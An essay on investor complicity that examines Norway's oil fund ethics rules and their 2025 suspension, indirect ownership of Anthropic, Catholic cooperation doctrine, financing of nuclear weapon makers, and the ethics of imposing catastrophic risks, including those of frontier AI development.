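The Government Pension Fund Global, usually called the oil fund, invests what the Norwegian state earns from oil and gas. Chief Investment Officer's *Norges Bank CEO Warns Disasters, Crises Could Wipe Out $2.4T SWF* puts it at $2.4 trillion, or more than $400,000 for each of Norway's 5.6 million people. It owns shares in more than 7,000 companies. Citizens have no accounts in it and cannot withdraw money, but the state spends a little of it every year, and the government expects it to pay for about 27% of the 2026 budget.

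Norwegians elect a parliament, which approves the most important rules for the state fund. The Ministry of Finance chooses an index, a list of thousands of shares and bonds for the fund to copy. Norges Bank, the central bank, buys the investments and votes the shares independently of the ministry. It may depart from the index within limits, but it stays close. About 97% of the fund's value comes from the money the state paid in and the return on the index. So Norway owns part of Alphabet mainly because the ministry chose an index that includes it.

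### How complicity became a rule about risk

In 2002 the government asked a committee led by the law professor Hans Petter Graver to propose ethical guidelines. The guidelines took effect in December 2004, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Graver Committee and Ethical Guidelines* (2007).

Norwegians disagree about ethics, so the committee looked for principles that people with different moral theories could accept. The Norwegian government's *The Petroleum Fund* gives the committee's reasoning. The committee refused to use the fund to punish anyone, so if a company has done something terrible, the fund should sell its holding only to avoid complicity in what the company may do next.

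The committee admitted that an investor who trades existing shares and bonds has no direct effect on a company's finances. If only consequences matter, she is unlikely to be an accomplice. But the committee thought a person who holds the door for a bank robber is an accomplice even if the robber could easily have opened it himself. Benefiting from a crime is not enough to make someone an accomplice. This excludes the robber's children, although his robberies pay for their upbringing, and a man who sells more burglar alarms when burglaries go up.

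The committee concluded that owning shares or bonds in a company may be complicity if one can expect the company to act grossly unethically. Its reasons were that the investor aims to earn a return from the company, has a lasting connection with it, and was free not to invest. These reasons concern a freely chosen connection more than any help the investor gives. The case for complicity is therefore weaker than it is for someone who holds the door for a robber, because buying Alphabet shares from another investor does almost nothing for Alphabet. Still, free choice explains why the robber's children are innocent, since they didn't choose their father.

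By that test, many Norwegians resemble the robber's children. The fund helps pay for their schools and hospitals whether or not they approve of its investments, and some of its beneficiaries are not yet born. The committee noted that many beneficiaries cannot choose the fund's manager. It therefore based the rules on widely shared values, but it didn't ask whether this lack of choice might excuse the beneficiaries. Adults who can vote have only a little more say over the fund than the children have over the robber.

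Under the guidelines, a five-member Council on Ethics asked whether there was an "unacceptable risk" that a company would contribute to serious wrongs or commit them itself. Suppose two clothing firms used forced labour last year. One has closed the factory and lets inspectors in, while the other won't answer letters. The Council can't know what either will do next year, but it can reasonably find the risk unacceptable at the second firm and not at the first.

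### Products, conduct and tobacco

Some companies fail the test because of what they make. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Interim ethical guidelines for the Government Pension Fund Global* (2026), which keep the older criteria, list tobacco, recreational cannabis and certain weapons, including nuclear ones, and set separate limits for coal. Other companies fail because of how they behave, for example by violating human rights, severely damaging the environment or selling weapons to armies that break the laws of war.

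Conduct cases are harder, because the company often only helps somebody else do wrong. *The Council’s activities, 2015–2025* describes how the Council on Ethics decided whether a company was closely enough connected to the wrongdoing. The Council followed a later committee, which said the connection may be close enough if the company causes, facilitates or encourages a business partner's violation, and can be looser if the violation is especially serious and foreseeable. In wars, the Council also asked how much the violation depended on the company and whether the company had adapted its products for the conflict. Selling an army ordinary trucks once would count for much less than supplying it for years with vehicles built to demolish houses.

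The Council gave advice and Norges Bank made the decisions. From 2015 to 2025 the bank excluded 88 companies on the Council's recommendation and placed 23 under observation. By the end of 2025 it had also excluded 65 over coal, without the Council's involvement. It let 20 companies back in after the Council found that the reasons for excluding them no longer applied.

The original guidelines allowed the fund to own tobacco companies. The ministry added tobacco to the exclusions after a review, and in January 2010 it announced that the fund had sold its shares in 17 producers. It argued mainly that attitudes had changed, citing Norway's tighter tobacco laws and the many countries that had joined a World Health Organization treaty on tobacco control. This argument fits the Graver committee's method of following values that Norwegians share.

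It is less obvious that tobacco companies wrong anybody. Adults choose to smoke, and Norway permits and taxes the sale of cigarettes. But many smokers became addicted as teenagers, and cigarettes harm people when used exactly as intended, so a cigarette manufacturer can't say that a customer misused its product, as a bulldozer manufacturer can.

Norges Bank has reported that excluding companies for their products, tobacco among them, has lowered the fund's return by only a few hundredths of a percentage point a year. One possible reason for the loss is that when many investors refuse to own a company, its shares become cheaper, and whoever still buys them earns more. The fund was worth 21,268 billion kroner at the end of 2025, so each hundredth of a percentage point is about 2.1 billion kroner a year, or 380 kroner for each Norwegian.

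### Why parliament suspended the rules

In August 2025 the fund sold its shares in Caterpillar, on the Council's advice, because the Israeli authorities were using the company's bulldozers in Gaza and the West Bank. The US State Department said it was "very troubled", according to Reuters' *Norway pauses wealth fund's ethical divestments*. Norway's finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, feared that the sale would become a "template". He explains in Bloomberg's *Norway Averted $230 Billion Tech Sale With Oil Fund Ethics Pause* (2025) that the fund might have had to sell up to $230 billion of technology shares. The Irish Times' *Norway suspends $2.1tn oil fund's ethics rules* (2025) notes that Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet all work for the Israeli government.

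On 4 November parliament voted 85 to 17 to change the rules (Bloomberg, *Norway Lawmakers Back Raising the Bar for Oil Fund Divestments*, 2025). The governing Labour Party had proposed the change that same day, without the usual committee stage, according to *Hva skjer med Oljefondets investeringer?* by the campaign group ICAN Norway.

Cecilie Hellestveit, who resigned from the Council in protest, said that the technology holdings had never been at risk and that the decision "had no root in reality" (Bloomberg, *Norway Big Tech Holdings Weren’t at Risk, Ex-Ethics Adviser Says*, 2025). If she is right, parliament had no need to give up the rules, whereas Stoltenberg's account implies that it gave them up when following them could have become expensive.

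Expense is a reasonable concern. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Government Follows Up on the Parliament’s Decision Regarding the Ethical Framework* (2025) gives the fund two equally important ethical aims, which are to earn returns for present and future generations and to stay out of companies that contribute to serious wrongs. But the $230 billion is the value of the shares, which the fund would have received and reinvested if it had sold them. The cost of selling would have been any returns lost by holding the replacements instead. If the technology shares had then earned two percentage points a year more than their replacements, that cost would have been $4.6 billion a year, or about $820 per Norwegian. This is far more than the fund loses by excluding tobacco companies, but far too little to ruin it.

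Under the interim rules, the Council still investigates companies, but it sends its findings to Norges Bank without publishing them. The bank may talk to a company, vote its shares, or sell them on ordinary investment grounds, but it can't exclude any more companies on ethical grounds. It could therefore receive a confidential report that a company is helping with war crimes and still keep the shares. If knowledge makes complicity worse, this arrangement is uncomfortable. Abolishing the Council would hardly be better, since the bank would then not know things it could easily have found out.

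A committee under Svein Gjedrem, a former governor of Norges Bank, delivered its review on 15 October 2026. Under its proposals, summarised in NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026), Norges Bank would normally try to influence a company first and exclude it if that failed. The Council would still assess risks but would no longer recommend what to do about them. The fund could also invest in some makers of nuclear weapons. Tveitdal adds in *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav* (2026) that financial considerations could sometimes outweigh ethical ones. The prime minister said that a consultation would come before a government proposal, according to News in English's *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (2026), and the interim rules still apply.

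Trying to influence the companies that prompted the suspension is a poor substitute for excluding them. The Graver committee pointed out that even a shareholder with 3% of a company can't give orders to its directors, and Alphabet's two founders control most of its votes. Nagell (2011) suggests in *Investor responsibility and Norway's Government Pension Fund* that large investors can combine persuasion with a threat to sell. But Alphabet has little reason to fear that threat when the fund's owners have just changed the rules to avoid selling.

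### From a Norwegian citizen to Anthropic

The fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, according to PeaceLink's *Stoltenberg and the suspension of the Norwegian sovereign wealth fund's ethics rules*. Its stake in any one company may differ, but suppose it owns 1.5% of both Alphabet and Amazon. The table combines that with the stakes that Amazon and Alphabet (through Google) hold in Anthropic.

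| Link | What it decides | Its share of the next link |
|---|---|---|
| A citizen | How to vote, and whether to object | One part in 5.6 million |
| The oil fund | Which companies to hold, and how to vote their shares | About 1.5% |
| Alphabet | Whether to finance Anthropic | 13.4% |
| Amazon | Whether to finance Anthropic | 14.6% |

The fund owns 1.5% of Alphabet, which owns 13.4% of Anthropic, so it indirectly owns 0.20% of Anthropic. It owns another 0.22% through Amazon. For every trillion dollars that Anthropic is worth, these two stakes come to $4.2 billion, or $750 for each Norwegian. Each citizen's share of Anthropic is about one part in 1.3 billion. The true figures are somewhat higher, because the fund also owns shares in other companies that have invested in Anthropic.

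This does not mean that Norwegians chose to pay Anthropic. By the same arithmetic, each Norwegian owned $27 of the $10 billion that Google spent on new Anthropic shares in November, but Alphabet's managers decided how to spend the money.

The chain can also be shorter. The fund directly owns about 1.5% of Alphabet, and Google develops its own frontier models, so if frontier development is wrong, Alphabet is a principal as well as a financier. If Anthropic enters the ministry's index, the fund will normally buy its shares too, without anyone in Norway having decided to invest in an AI lab.

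### Whether blame divides as ownership does

Nagell describes two accounts of responsibility that can make blame seem to shrink at each link, as the figures do. On one, an investor's responsibility depends on what would have happened without her, and on the other, it depends on how much her choice changed the probability of the harm. On both, she is responsible only for what she causes, so a small shareholder usually has less to answer for than a large one.

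But shares of ownership don't measure what people cause. If Norway's population doubled, each citizen's part of Anthropic would halve, although nobody had behaved any differently. A citizen who campaigned for the suspension owns as much of the fund as one who marched against it. Dividing blame by ownership also leaves no clear place for the managers' responsibility. If Alphabet's shareholders take on all of its blame in proportion to their shares, none is left for the executives who chose to invest in Anthropic, and if the executives keep their blame, it hasn't really been divided among the shareholders.

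Proportional shares make more sense for the duty to repair, which is where Kutz uses them. Suppose Anthropic caused damage and still owed $10 billion that it couldn't pay. If we ignore limited liability and pass the debt up the chain, the fund would owe $42 million, or about $7.50 per Norwegian. The debt can be divided this way because the victims are owed a definite sum, whereas blame has no definite total to divide.

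Blame can't, as a general rule, stop at the first free choice by somebody else, because then nobody would be complicit in what another person freely does. Someone who financed a burglary would be blameless because the burglar chose to commit it. So the fact that Norges Bank didn't tell Alphabet to invest in Anthropic isn't enough by itself to end the citizen's responsibility. The rule that would end it there is close to the autonomy principle, which Kutz rejects.

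The rule sounds plausible mainly because people often can't foresee what others will choose. The Graver committee said that an investor isn't complicit in actions she couldn't have anticipated. A fund that bought Alphabet shares in 2010 couldn't have anticipated Alphabet's investment in Anthropic, which didn't exist yet, but a fund that still holds the shares in December 2026 can easily learn of the investment because it has been widely reported.

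It seems better to hold each party in the chain fully responsible for its own act. When two men beat up a third, each is guilty of assault, and neither is less to blame because the other helped. Similarly, Anthropic is responsible for what it builds, Alphabet for funding it, the ministry for its choice of index, Norges Bank for how it uses its votes, and the citizen for how she uses hers. A backer who sends the burglar's loan through two friends is no less to blame than if she had lent it directly, and the friends become accomplices too.

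This view doesn't make the citizen very guilty, because her own act may be minor. If she voted in an election where nobody mentioned AI, she has little to answer for. Her guilt depends on what she knew and what she could have done, and we can learn almost nothing about either from the size of her shareholding.

### Formal and material cooperation

Catholic theologians have been assessing degrees of complicity in chains of this kind for centuries. In 1679 Pope Innocent XI condemned the opinion that a servant commits no mortal sin if, afraid of losing his place, he helps his master climb through a window to rape a woman, whether by carrying the ladder or by opening a door. The pope thought that fear did not excuse the servant, even though he did not want the rape to happen.

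Theologians call cooperation in a wrong *formal* if the helper shares the wrongdoer's intention, and they hold that it is never permissible. Cooperation without that shared intention is *material*, and it can be permissible if the helper's act is not wrong in itself and he has a good enough reason. How good the reason must be depends on how grave the wrong is and whether the help is *proximate*, meaning close to the wrongful act, or *remote*. The servant under the window is proximate and would need an extremely strong reason. A carpenter who sold the household a ladder after hearing ugly rumours about the master is remote, and the need to earn a living might be reason enough.

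If Anthropic does wrong by imposing an unjustified risk, Alphabet cooperates in that wrong by investing. Its cooperation is material, since it presumably doesn't want people exposed to the risk, but fairly proximate. Norway's fund is more remote, and Norwegian citizens are more remote still. The fund also has a serious reason to invest, which is to pay for the country's pensions and hospitals. A theologian could therefore condemn Alphabet's investment in Anthropic and still allow Norway to own shares in Alphabet.

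Under the doctrine, distance is a reason for leniency, but it is never decisive. The fund's excuse for holding Alphabet shares would weaken if it could easily replace them with equally good ones, however many links lay between it and Anthropic. Theologians also ask whether someone's cooperation will lead others into wrongdoing, which they call scandal. This concern is greater for the oil fund than for a private saver because, as the Graver committee pointed out, other investors watch the fund and may follow it.

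The doctrine gives less guidance when the possible harm is enormous. A remote helper ordinarily needs only a modest reason for helping. But if the wrong is to risk killing everybody, its gravity calls for a stronger reason while the helper's remoteness calls for a weaker one, and theologians have no scale for comparing the two. People who accept every part of the doctrine could still disagree about whether Norway may hold its Alphabet shares.

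### Savers who cannot choose

The oil fund publishes its holdings, so Norwegians can find out what it owns, but many people with pensions can't find out what their own funds hold. Smith separates *shareowners*, who are entitled to the income from shares, from *shareholders*, who trade them and control the votes. Someone with a workplace pension is usually only a shareowner, and the shareholder is a fund manager she has never heard of.

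Kutz thinks savers are responsible for what their fund managers do, because the managers are their chosen representatives. This view has some merit, since if you hire an agent to sell your house and he lies to the buyer about the roof, you can't keep the extra money just because you didn't lie yourself.

Smith replies that many savers didn't choose the manager. Their pension trustees did, and may not tell them who it is. She thinks state schemes can be worse. Singapore, as she describes it, makes people put part of their salary into a state investment company that doesn't have to disclose what it buys. She compares this to acting under duress. Her objection seems right, because nobody would blame the house seller for his agent's lie if the law had imposed the agent on him and the agent had hidden the sale from him, though he might still have to return the money.

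Index funds are a harder case for Smith. She considers a strict view, taken from Aristotle, that people act involuntarily only through compulsion or ignorance. An investor who chooses an index fund for herself is neither compelled nor ignorant, as long as she knows roughly what is in it. The investor can't excuse herself by saying she didn't want Alphabet in particular, just as a man who buys a box of second-hand tools, knowing that one of them is stolen, can't excuse himself by saying he only wanted the box. Rather than claim she had no choice, she could better defend herself by saying that she bought existing shares, usually from other investors, and so gave Alphabet little or no help.

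Norwegians fall between the buyer of an index fund and the member of a secretive pension scheme. They have less choice than the buyer, because they can't leave the oil fund without leaving the country. But they can look up its holdings and elect the people who write its rules, which the pension scheme member can't do.

When savers can't choose how their money is invested, someone else usually can, such as the trustees who choose a manager or the ministry that chooses an index. In Norway, 85 members of parliament voted to suspend the exclusion rules after a public argument about which companies' shares the fund might otherwise have to sell. They acted much more deliberately than any ordinary citizen, and if keeping those shares was wrong, they are much more to blame. A citizen who thinks it was wrong can tell the government so in the consultation on the Gjedrem review, or vote for someone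 else.

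## Nuclear weapon makers and risk without harm

The Gjedrem review would also let Norway's oil fund buy shares in some companies that build nuclear weapons, which the fund has long refused to do. Fawzi Warsame, who leads the Labour Party's youth organisation, objected to earning money "at the risk of wiping out humanity", according to News in English.

The objection to financing nuclear weapon makers concerns a risk. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, so the catastrophe people fear from this financing has not happened. A lender isn't complicit in a burglary that never happens, and by the same reasoning a bank can't be complicit in a nuclear war that nobody has fought. If a loan to a missile maker makes the bank complicit in anything, it must be some other wrong that has already taken place. Critics of AI labs also need to identify such a wrong, since the worst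 harms they fear haven't happened either.

### Who finances the weapons

The Dutch peace organisation PAX and the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) track who finances nuclear weapon makers in a series called *Don't Bank on the Bomb*. The latest report, *Investing in the Arms Race* (April 2026), covers 25 companies that help make or maintain nuclear weapons for China, France, India, Britain and the United States. Between January 2023 and September 2025, 301 financial institutions had significant dealings with these companies, up from 260 in the previous report. They held more than $709 billion in shares and bonds and provided just under $300 billion in loans and underwriting (helping a company sell new shares or bonds). The rise in the number of institutions followed years of decline, according to TRT World's *300+ firms accelerate investments in atomic weapons as global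 conflicts multiply*.

Much of this money doesn't pay for bombs. Airbus and Boeing, for example, earn only a very small part of their revenue from nuclear parts. Investors presumably bought most of the shares and bonds from other investors, not from the companies. The value of the holdings rose by more than $195 billion between the two counts, but higher prices may explain some of that. Over ten years, defence shares returned 320% and shares in general 198%, according to IPE, a pensions magazine. Loans and underwriting, which rose by $29.8 billion, are a better guide to how much financiers help, because they bring the companies new money.

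An earlier report by the same groups profiled 109 institutions that restrict investment in nuclear weapon makers (ICAN). Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, some European funds have loosened their restrictions. PFA, Denmark's biggest pension fund, used to exclude companies that make components for nuclear weapons. It has readmitted about ten defence and aerospace companies, including Airbus, BAE Systems and Boeing, because it thinks Europe must do more for its own security (IPE).

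Another Danish fund, AkademikerPension, readmitted nine companies with links to European nuclear weapons. Its chief executive said the fund was "not doing this to invest in nuclear weapons", according to Chief Investment Officer's *‘Imperialist Russia’ Causes Another European Fund to Reinstate Weapons Manufacturers*. He didn't want a small amount of nuclear work by these companies to stop the fund from supporting European defence. The fund still excludes companies tied to nuclear programmes outside Europe, including America's. In March 2026 it excluded one more American company and three Chinese ones, European Pensions' *AkademikerPension excludes four arms manufacturers* reports.

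KPA Pension in Sweden began to allow defence shares in 2026 but still excludes nuclear weapons. The pension fund of Waltham Forest, a London borough, is leaving the defence industry altogether, after its advisers found that doing so wouldn't cost much.

### When a loan counts as assistance

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons forbids its members to make, possess or use these weapons, or to assist, "in any way", anyone who does. By September 2025, 95 states had signed it and 74 had ratified it, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons At A Glance*. Neither Norway nor any state with nuclear weapons has joined.

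The treaty doesn't mention financing. Don't Bank on the Bomb has collected governments' statements on this from the 2017 negotiations. Cuba, Indonesia and several others wanted to ban financing by name. Austria's delegate thought a government loan for another country's nuclear weapons plainly counted as assistance already. He worried that a separate ban would raise awkward questions about ordinary banks, such as one that lends to a company that also makes some nuclear weapon parts.

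According to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The prohibition on assistance, encouragement, or inducement*, the treaty allows an ordinary purchase of shares in a weapon maker, but not a controlling stake or a loan earmarked for nuclear work. The rule about loans is easy to evade because money is fungible. A general loan to a company that mostly builds nuclear missiles may help the missile programme as much as an earmarked one.

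A state can break the rule on assistance even if the activity it assists never takes place. *The prohibition to assist, encourage or induce prohibited activities*, a briefing note by the International Committee of the Red Cross, explains that the rule is a separate obligation. The help must be significant, though it needn't be essential. The Ban Monitor adds that the activity must be more than a theoretical possibility.

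For most lenders this hardly matters, because the treaty bans making the weapons as well as using them. A bank that lends money for a warhead has assisted a banned activity once the company builds it, even if the warhead is never used and is eventually scrapped. The treaty's members have agreed that making the weapon is already wrong, but anyone who wants to persuade the rest of the world has to explain why.

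### What is wrong with a risk that comes to nothing

The mathematician Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares today's AI labs with the Trinity test, the first nuclear explosion, in July 1945. Physicists on the Manhattan Project had wondered whether the blast might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought it very unlikely, and we now know that it couldn't have happened. But a report that three of them wrote in 1946, after the test, ended by calling further work "highly desirable", because their argument was complicated and they had too few experiments to support it. Häggström sees the same pattern in OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that the model probably couldn't yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, and that these risks needed more research.

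Suppose the man in charge of the Trinity test had put the chance of igniting the atmosphere at 1 in 100 and gone ahead anyway. Fallout aside, nobody was actually in danger. Even so, most people would say that he wronged everyone on Earth. Philosophers explain this in different ways.

Claire Finkelstein, a legal theorist, argues that a risk is itself a harm. People have an interest in not being exposed to danger, and exposing them sets back that interest even if nothing goes wrong. This fits how a tenant might feel on learning that her landlord let her sleep for years beside a leaking gas pipe. Stephen Perry, probably the strongest critic of this view, denies that a risk is a harm in itself. When we call something risky, we are often describing what we don't know. Physicists with a better theory would have put the risk of a nuclear explosion igniting the atmosphere at zero, and it is hard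 to see how a gap in their knowledge could have harmed a farmer in Peru.

John Oberdiek thinks that risks take away secure options. If someone hides traps on several of the paths across a field, a walker has fewer safe ways to cross, and so less autonomy, even if she misses every trap. A risk of human extinction would be an extreme case, since nowhere would be safe. The best objection to such views seems to me to be Thomas Rowe's, that a mere risk doesn't interfere with anyone's interests. The traps make some paths unsafe, but the atmosphere couldn't burn, so every path on Earth was as safe from ignition in July 1945 as it had been in June.

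David McCarthy holds that we each have a right that other people not impose risks of harm on us. A man who plays Russian roulette with a sleeping neighbour violates her right when he pulls the trigger, even if the chamber is empty. Judith Jarvis Thomson, the best-known critic of such a right, rejected it before McCarthy defended it. The main difficulty is that almost everything we do puts somebody at some risk. If the right covers every risk, a woman who drives to work violates the rights of every pedestrian she passes, and if it covers only large risks, we need to know how large. McCarthy can reply that the driver has a good enough reason to override the right, but to distinguish her from a missile maker, we then need an account of which reasons are good enough.

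Sven Ove Hansson offers such an account, based on fairness. He thinks it acceptable to expose a person to a risk only if this is part of a fair social practice of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Drivers pass this test, more or less, because the people they endanger also benefit from roads. Barbara Fried argues that when philosophers who reject cost-benefit analysis say which risky acts are wrong, their tests are hard to distinguish from it. Hansson's test, for example, requires us to add up a practice's costs and benefits to find out whether it works to someone's advantage. But Hansson considers the advantage to each person, so a factory that makes a million people slightly richer by endangering a thousand others, who gain nothing, might pass a cost-benefit test and fail his.

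Views based on rights or fairness seem to handle the Trinity case better than views based on harm or lost options. They let us judge the man in charge by the evidence he had, and on that evidence he was risking other people's lives for a purpose most of them had never heard of. If this is right, people who impose an unjustified risk act wrongly when they impose it, whether or not harm follows.

### Whether a financier can be complicit in a risk

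The financier of an unjustified risk can then be complicit in the wrong of imposing it. She needn't be complicit in any deaths.

This fits easily with the theory of Lepora and Goodin, who judge contributions in advance, whether or not the wrong ever occurs. They discuss a back-up assassin who is needed only if the first assassin's gun jams. Her part is potentially essential even if the first shot turns out to be fatal. A bank that finances a missile submarine is in a similar position, because one purpose of the submarine is to fire if an enemy has destroyed the missiles on land.

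Kutz's theory needs more work to fit this case, because the airmen over Dresden took part in an actual firestorm, whereas a missile maker's staff and lenders have burned no city. To apply his principle, we have to describe their joint activity as something already under way, such as keeping a city within half an hour of destruction. A lender can intend to do her part in that while hoping that nobody ever launches a missile. Gardner thinks that accomplices must make a difference through the principal's actions, so he would ask how her loan affected the risk.

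English criminal law can punish someone for helping with a crime that never happens. Suppose a man lends his van to a robber, and the police arrest the robber for something else the night before the planned robbery. The law used to let the van's owner go free, because there was no robbery for him to be an accomplice to. Under the Serious Crime Act 2007, he commits an offence if he believed that the robbery would take place and that his van would help. The Act doesn't make him an accomplice to a robbery, but it treats the help as an offence of its own, much as the nuclear ban treaty does.

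The analogy with the van is imperfect because the van's owner expects a robbery, whereas a bank that lends to a missile maker expects that nobody will ever fire the missiles. A closer comparison is reckless endangerment, a crime in many American states. A person commits it by recklessly creating a serious danger to others, even if nobody gets hurt. Someone who knowingly pays for such conduct has helped with a crime that is complete once the danger exists.

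### Moral luck

Two banks might make identical loans to two equally careful missile makers in different countries. In one country, a radar fault produces a false warning of attack, the officer on duty believes it, and millions of people die. In the other, the same fault occurs, but the officer is more sceptical and waits. Neither bank has any influence over who is on duty.

Many people would blame the first bank more. But they also tend to believe that people don't deserve blame for what they couldn't control, which would make the two banks equally blameworthy. Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams made this problem famous in the 1970s and called it moral luck.

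Luck makes a large difference to each bank's duty to repair, since the first has victims to compensate and the second doesn't. It is much less clear that luck affects how badly they behaved. I think the principle about control is more plausible than the feeling that the first bank is worse, since that feeling may come largely from knowing there are victims.

If financing a risk can be wrong even when no harm results, investors in nuclear weapons can't defend themselves simply by saying that no nuclear war has occurred. They can say that 81 years without one are evidence that the risk was small, but this is strong evidence only against high risks. If the chance of nuclear war had been 5% every year, the chance of avoiding one for 81 years would have been about 1.6%, so a risk that high is hard to believe. With a chance of 1% a year, we would have avoided one about 44% of the time. The 81 years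 are therefore weak evidence about whether the risk was 1% a year or almost zero. They may be even weaker evidence than these figures suggest, because nobody would be left to do the calculation after the worst kind of war.

### Eight million expected deaths

An activity with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people alive has an expected death toll of 8 million. Few people expect a nuclear war to kill everyone, but the example uses that outcome to keep the arithmetic simple.

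A financier who supplied a thousandth of the money might count a thousandth of this, or 8,000 expected deaths, as hers. A thousandth of the financing that PAX and ICAN found is about $1 billion, so some large banks and funds probably have a share this large. For each person on Earth, the financier's share is a one in a million chance of being killed, roughly the risk of driving a few hundred kilometres. That is a small risk for one person, but she has imposed it on 8 billion people.

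Her share of the risk is different from how much she changes it. The table shows what might have happened if she had kept her money.

| If she had refused | Chance of catastrophe without her | Expected deaths her money added | Her share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another lender would have replaced her | 1 in 1,000 | 0 | 8,000 |
| The company would have done a thousandth less | 0.999 in 1,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
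| The whole project would have collapsed | 0 | 8 million | 8,000 |
| A more reckless lender would have replaced her | 1.1 in 1,000 | −800,000 | 8,000 |

Her share is the same in every row because it depends only on how much of the money she supplied, while the third column depends on what other people would have done. In the last row, her investment made the world safer, although she still supplied a thousandth of the money.

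For someone deciding whether to invest, the third column matters more. Derek Parfit showed why with an example about trapped miners. Four people on a platform can raise a lift and save a hundred men. You could be one of the four, or you could save ten other people elsewhere on your own while a fifth person takes your place on the platform. If you credit yourself with an equal share of the hundred lives, you will stay, because 25 is more than ten. The ten others will then die, even though the hundred would have been saved without you.

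Other lenders would probably replace most individual lenders to nuclear weapon makers. PAX and ICAN report that Honeywell alone has outstanding nuclear contracts potentially worth at least $75 billion, and banks like to lend to companies with that much work ahead of them. If each of a thousand lenders is replaceable, each adds zero expected deaths, but together they finance a risk of 8 million expected deaths. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it does no harm by itself. So a lender who adds nothing to the risk can still be complicit in it, though she has less reason to think that refusing will help anyone.

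Neither number measures her blame. Her share would halve if the company borrowed twice as much from others for the same project, and the difference she makes depends on how eager those others are. The 8 million is also an average. In 999 cases out of 1,000 nobody dies, and in the remaining case everyone does, which isn't much like 8 million separate deaths. Häggström calculates that a product with a one in a million chance of killing everyone would kill 8,000 people on average. He thinks this should carry very serious weight, but he won't call such a risk forbidden on that calculation alone, because philosophers still disagree about how to treat tiny chances of enormous losses.

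He also warns that risks accumulate. If people accept a certain risk for one AI model, they will presumably accept it for the next. A 1 in 1,000 chance each year comes to about 9.5% over a century.

### The defence that the danger makes us safer

Presenting his review, Gjedrem said it was ethical to produce nuclear weapons within the limits of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because the weapons protect Norway (ICAN's *Norwegian review recommends opening wealth fund to nuclear weapons producers*). Unlike the newer treaty banning nuclear weapons, the Non-Proliferation Treaty accepts five states as nuclear powers for the time being. Finance minister Stoltenberg called it a paradox that Norway relies on NATO's nuclear weapons but its wealth fund can't own the companies that make them credible.

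If nuclear weapons save lives on average, as this defence claims, there may be no wrong for investors to be complicit in. Suppose there would be a 20% chance this century of a world war that kills 50 million people if nuclear weapons didn't exist, which makes 10 million expected deaths. With the weapons, the chance of that war is only 2%, or 1 million expected deaths, but there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that everyone dies, which adds 8 million. The total is 9 million, so the weapons save a million lives on average. If the chance that everyone dies is 1 in 800 instead, the total is 11 million, and the weapons cause a million more deaths than they prevent. Nobody can measure these chances accurately enough to tell the two cases apart.

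The defence also covers only as many weapons as deterrence needs. Companies are now enlarging and upgrading several countries' arsenals, and new loans help them do it. A lender would have to argue that the additions themselves make war less likely, not just that having some arsenal does.

The review also applies the deterrence argument unevenly. It would readmit companies only from nuclear states that belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and are allied with Norway, as NHH explains. Chinese companies would stay excluded, even though China belongs to the treaty. If deterrence works by making each side afraid to attack, Chinese missiles contribute to it too. The committee is reasonably concerned with Norway's security, but protecting Norway isn't the same as lowering the risk for everyone.

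Stoltenberg's paradox is also less paradoxical than it looks. A joint letter on the Church of Norway's website points out that buying military equipment from a company is a single transaction, while an investor becomes a part-owner who profits from everything the company does, including its nuclear weapons. This is a fair point about ownership but a weaker one about helping the company, because a government that orders fighter jets gives the manufacturer far more money than a fund that buys its shares from another investor.

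AI labs can similarly argue that powerful AI is coming anyway, and that the world is safer if careful developers are at the front. A careful lab can discover safety methods that its rivals copy, and it can show governments which rules are workable. Suppose the other labs alone would impose a risk of 10 in 1,000. The careful lab's methods reduce this to 7, but its own models add 2, and its rivals hurry to keep up, which adds another 2. The total is 11, so the careful lab has slightly increased the risk. If its rivals hadn't hurried, the total would have been 9.

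A nuclear missile is supposed to protect people by staying in its silo, whereas a lab's models are already in use, and any danger they pose comes from building and using them in the ordinary way. The lab's argument also depends on its being more careful than whoever would otherwise be in its place. As Häggström recounts, OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI distrusted OpenAI. Each group thought it would be safer than the last, and each added another competitor to the race. This doesn't prove that any of them was mistaken, but an investor who relies on the argument needs evidence that the lab she funds reduces the risk overall, not just that it has good intentions.

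### Consent and who gets the benefits

Häggström imagines a taxi driver who sees a drawbridge starting to rise and asks his passengers whether he should try to jump it. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would say no, but the driver at least asks. Häggström complains that AI companies have asked hardly any of the 8 billion people whose lives they may be risking.

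It isn't obvious how people could consent to such risks. If every person had a veto, nobody could build a dam or an airport. Without a veto, people can't opt out, so, as Hansson points out, it is misleading to talk about informed consent. Häggström concludes that the medical idea of consent doesn't suit projects on this scale. He asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which voters understand the risks and the parties campaign on them.

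People in NATO countries have given something like consent to nuclear weapons by voting for decades for governments that support the alliance. People in the rest of the world haven't. Fiji, for example, where a large nuclear war could also ruin harvests, asked in 2017 for a treaty banning the weapons and their financing. The 74 states that have ratified the treaty have come as close as a state can to refusing consent.

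The benefits are also uneven. Norwegians get whatever protection the weapons provide, and investors in the companies have had excellent returns. A farmer in Fiji gets no returns, and he is protected only if deterrence keeps the peace in the Pacific. By Hansson's test, it is hard to justify exposing him to the risk.

Frontier AI may do better on this test, because a cure for malaria or a good free tutor would help people in every country. But a lab's investors also have a claim on its profits, while the farmer, who owns no shares, would die in a catastrophe just as they would. Wider access to the products, or a tax that shared out the profits, would make the risk fairer to him but would not reduce it.

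## FTX's Anthropic stake and benefiting from wrongdoing

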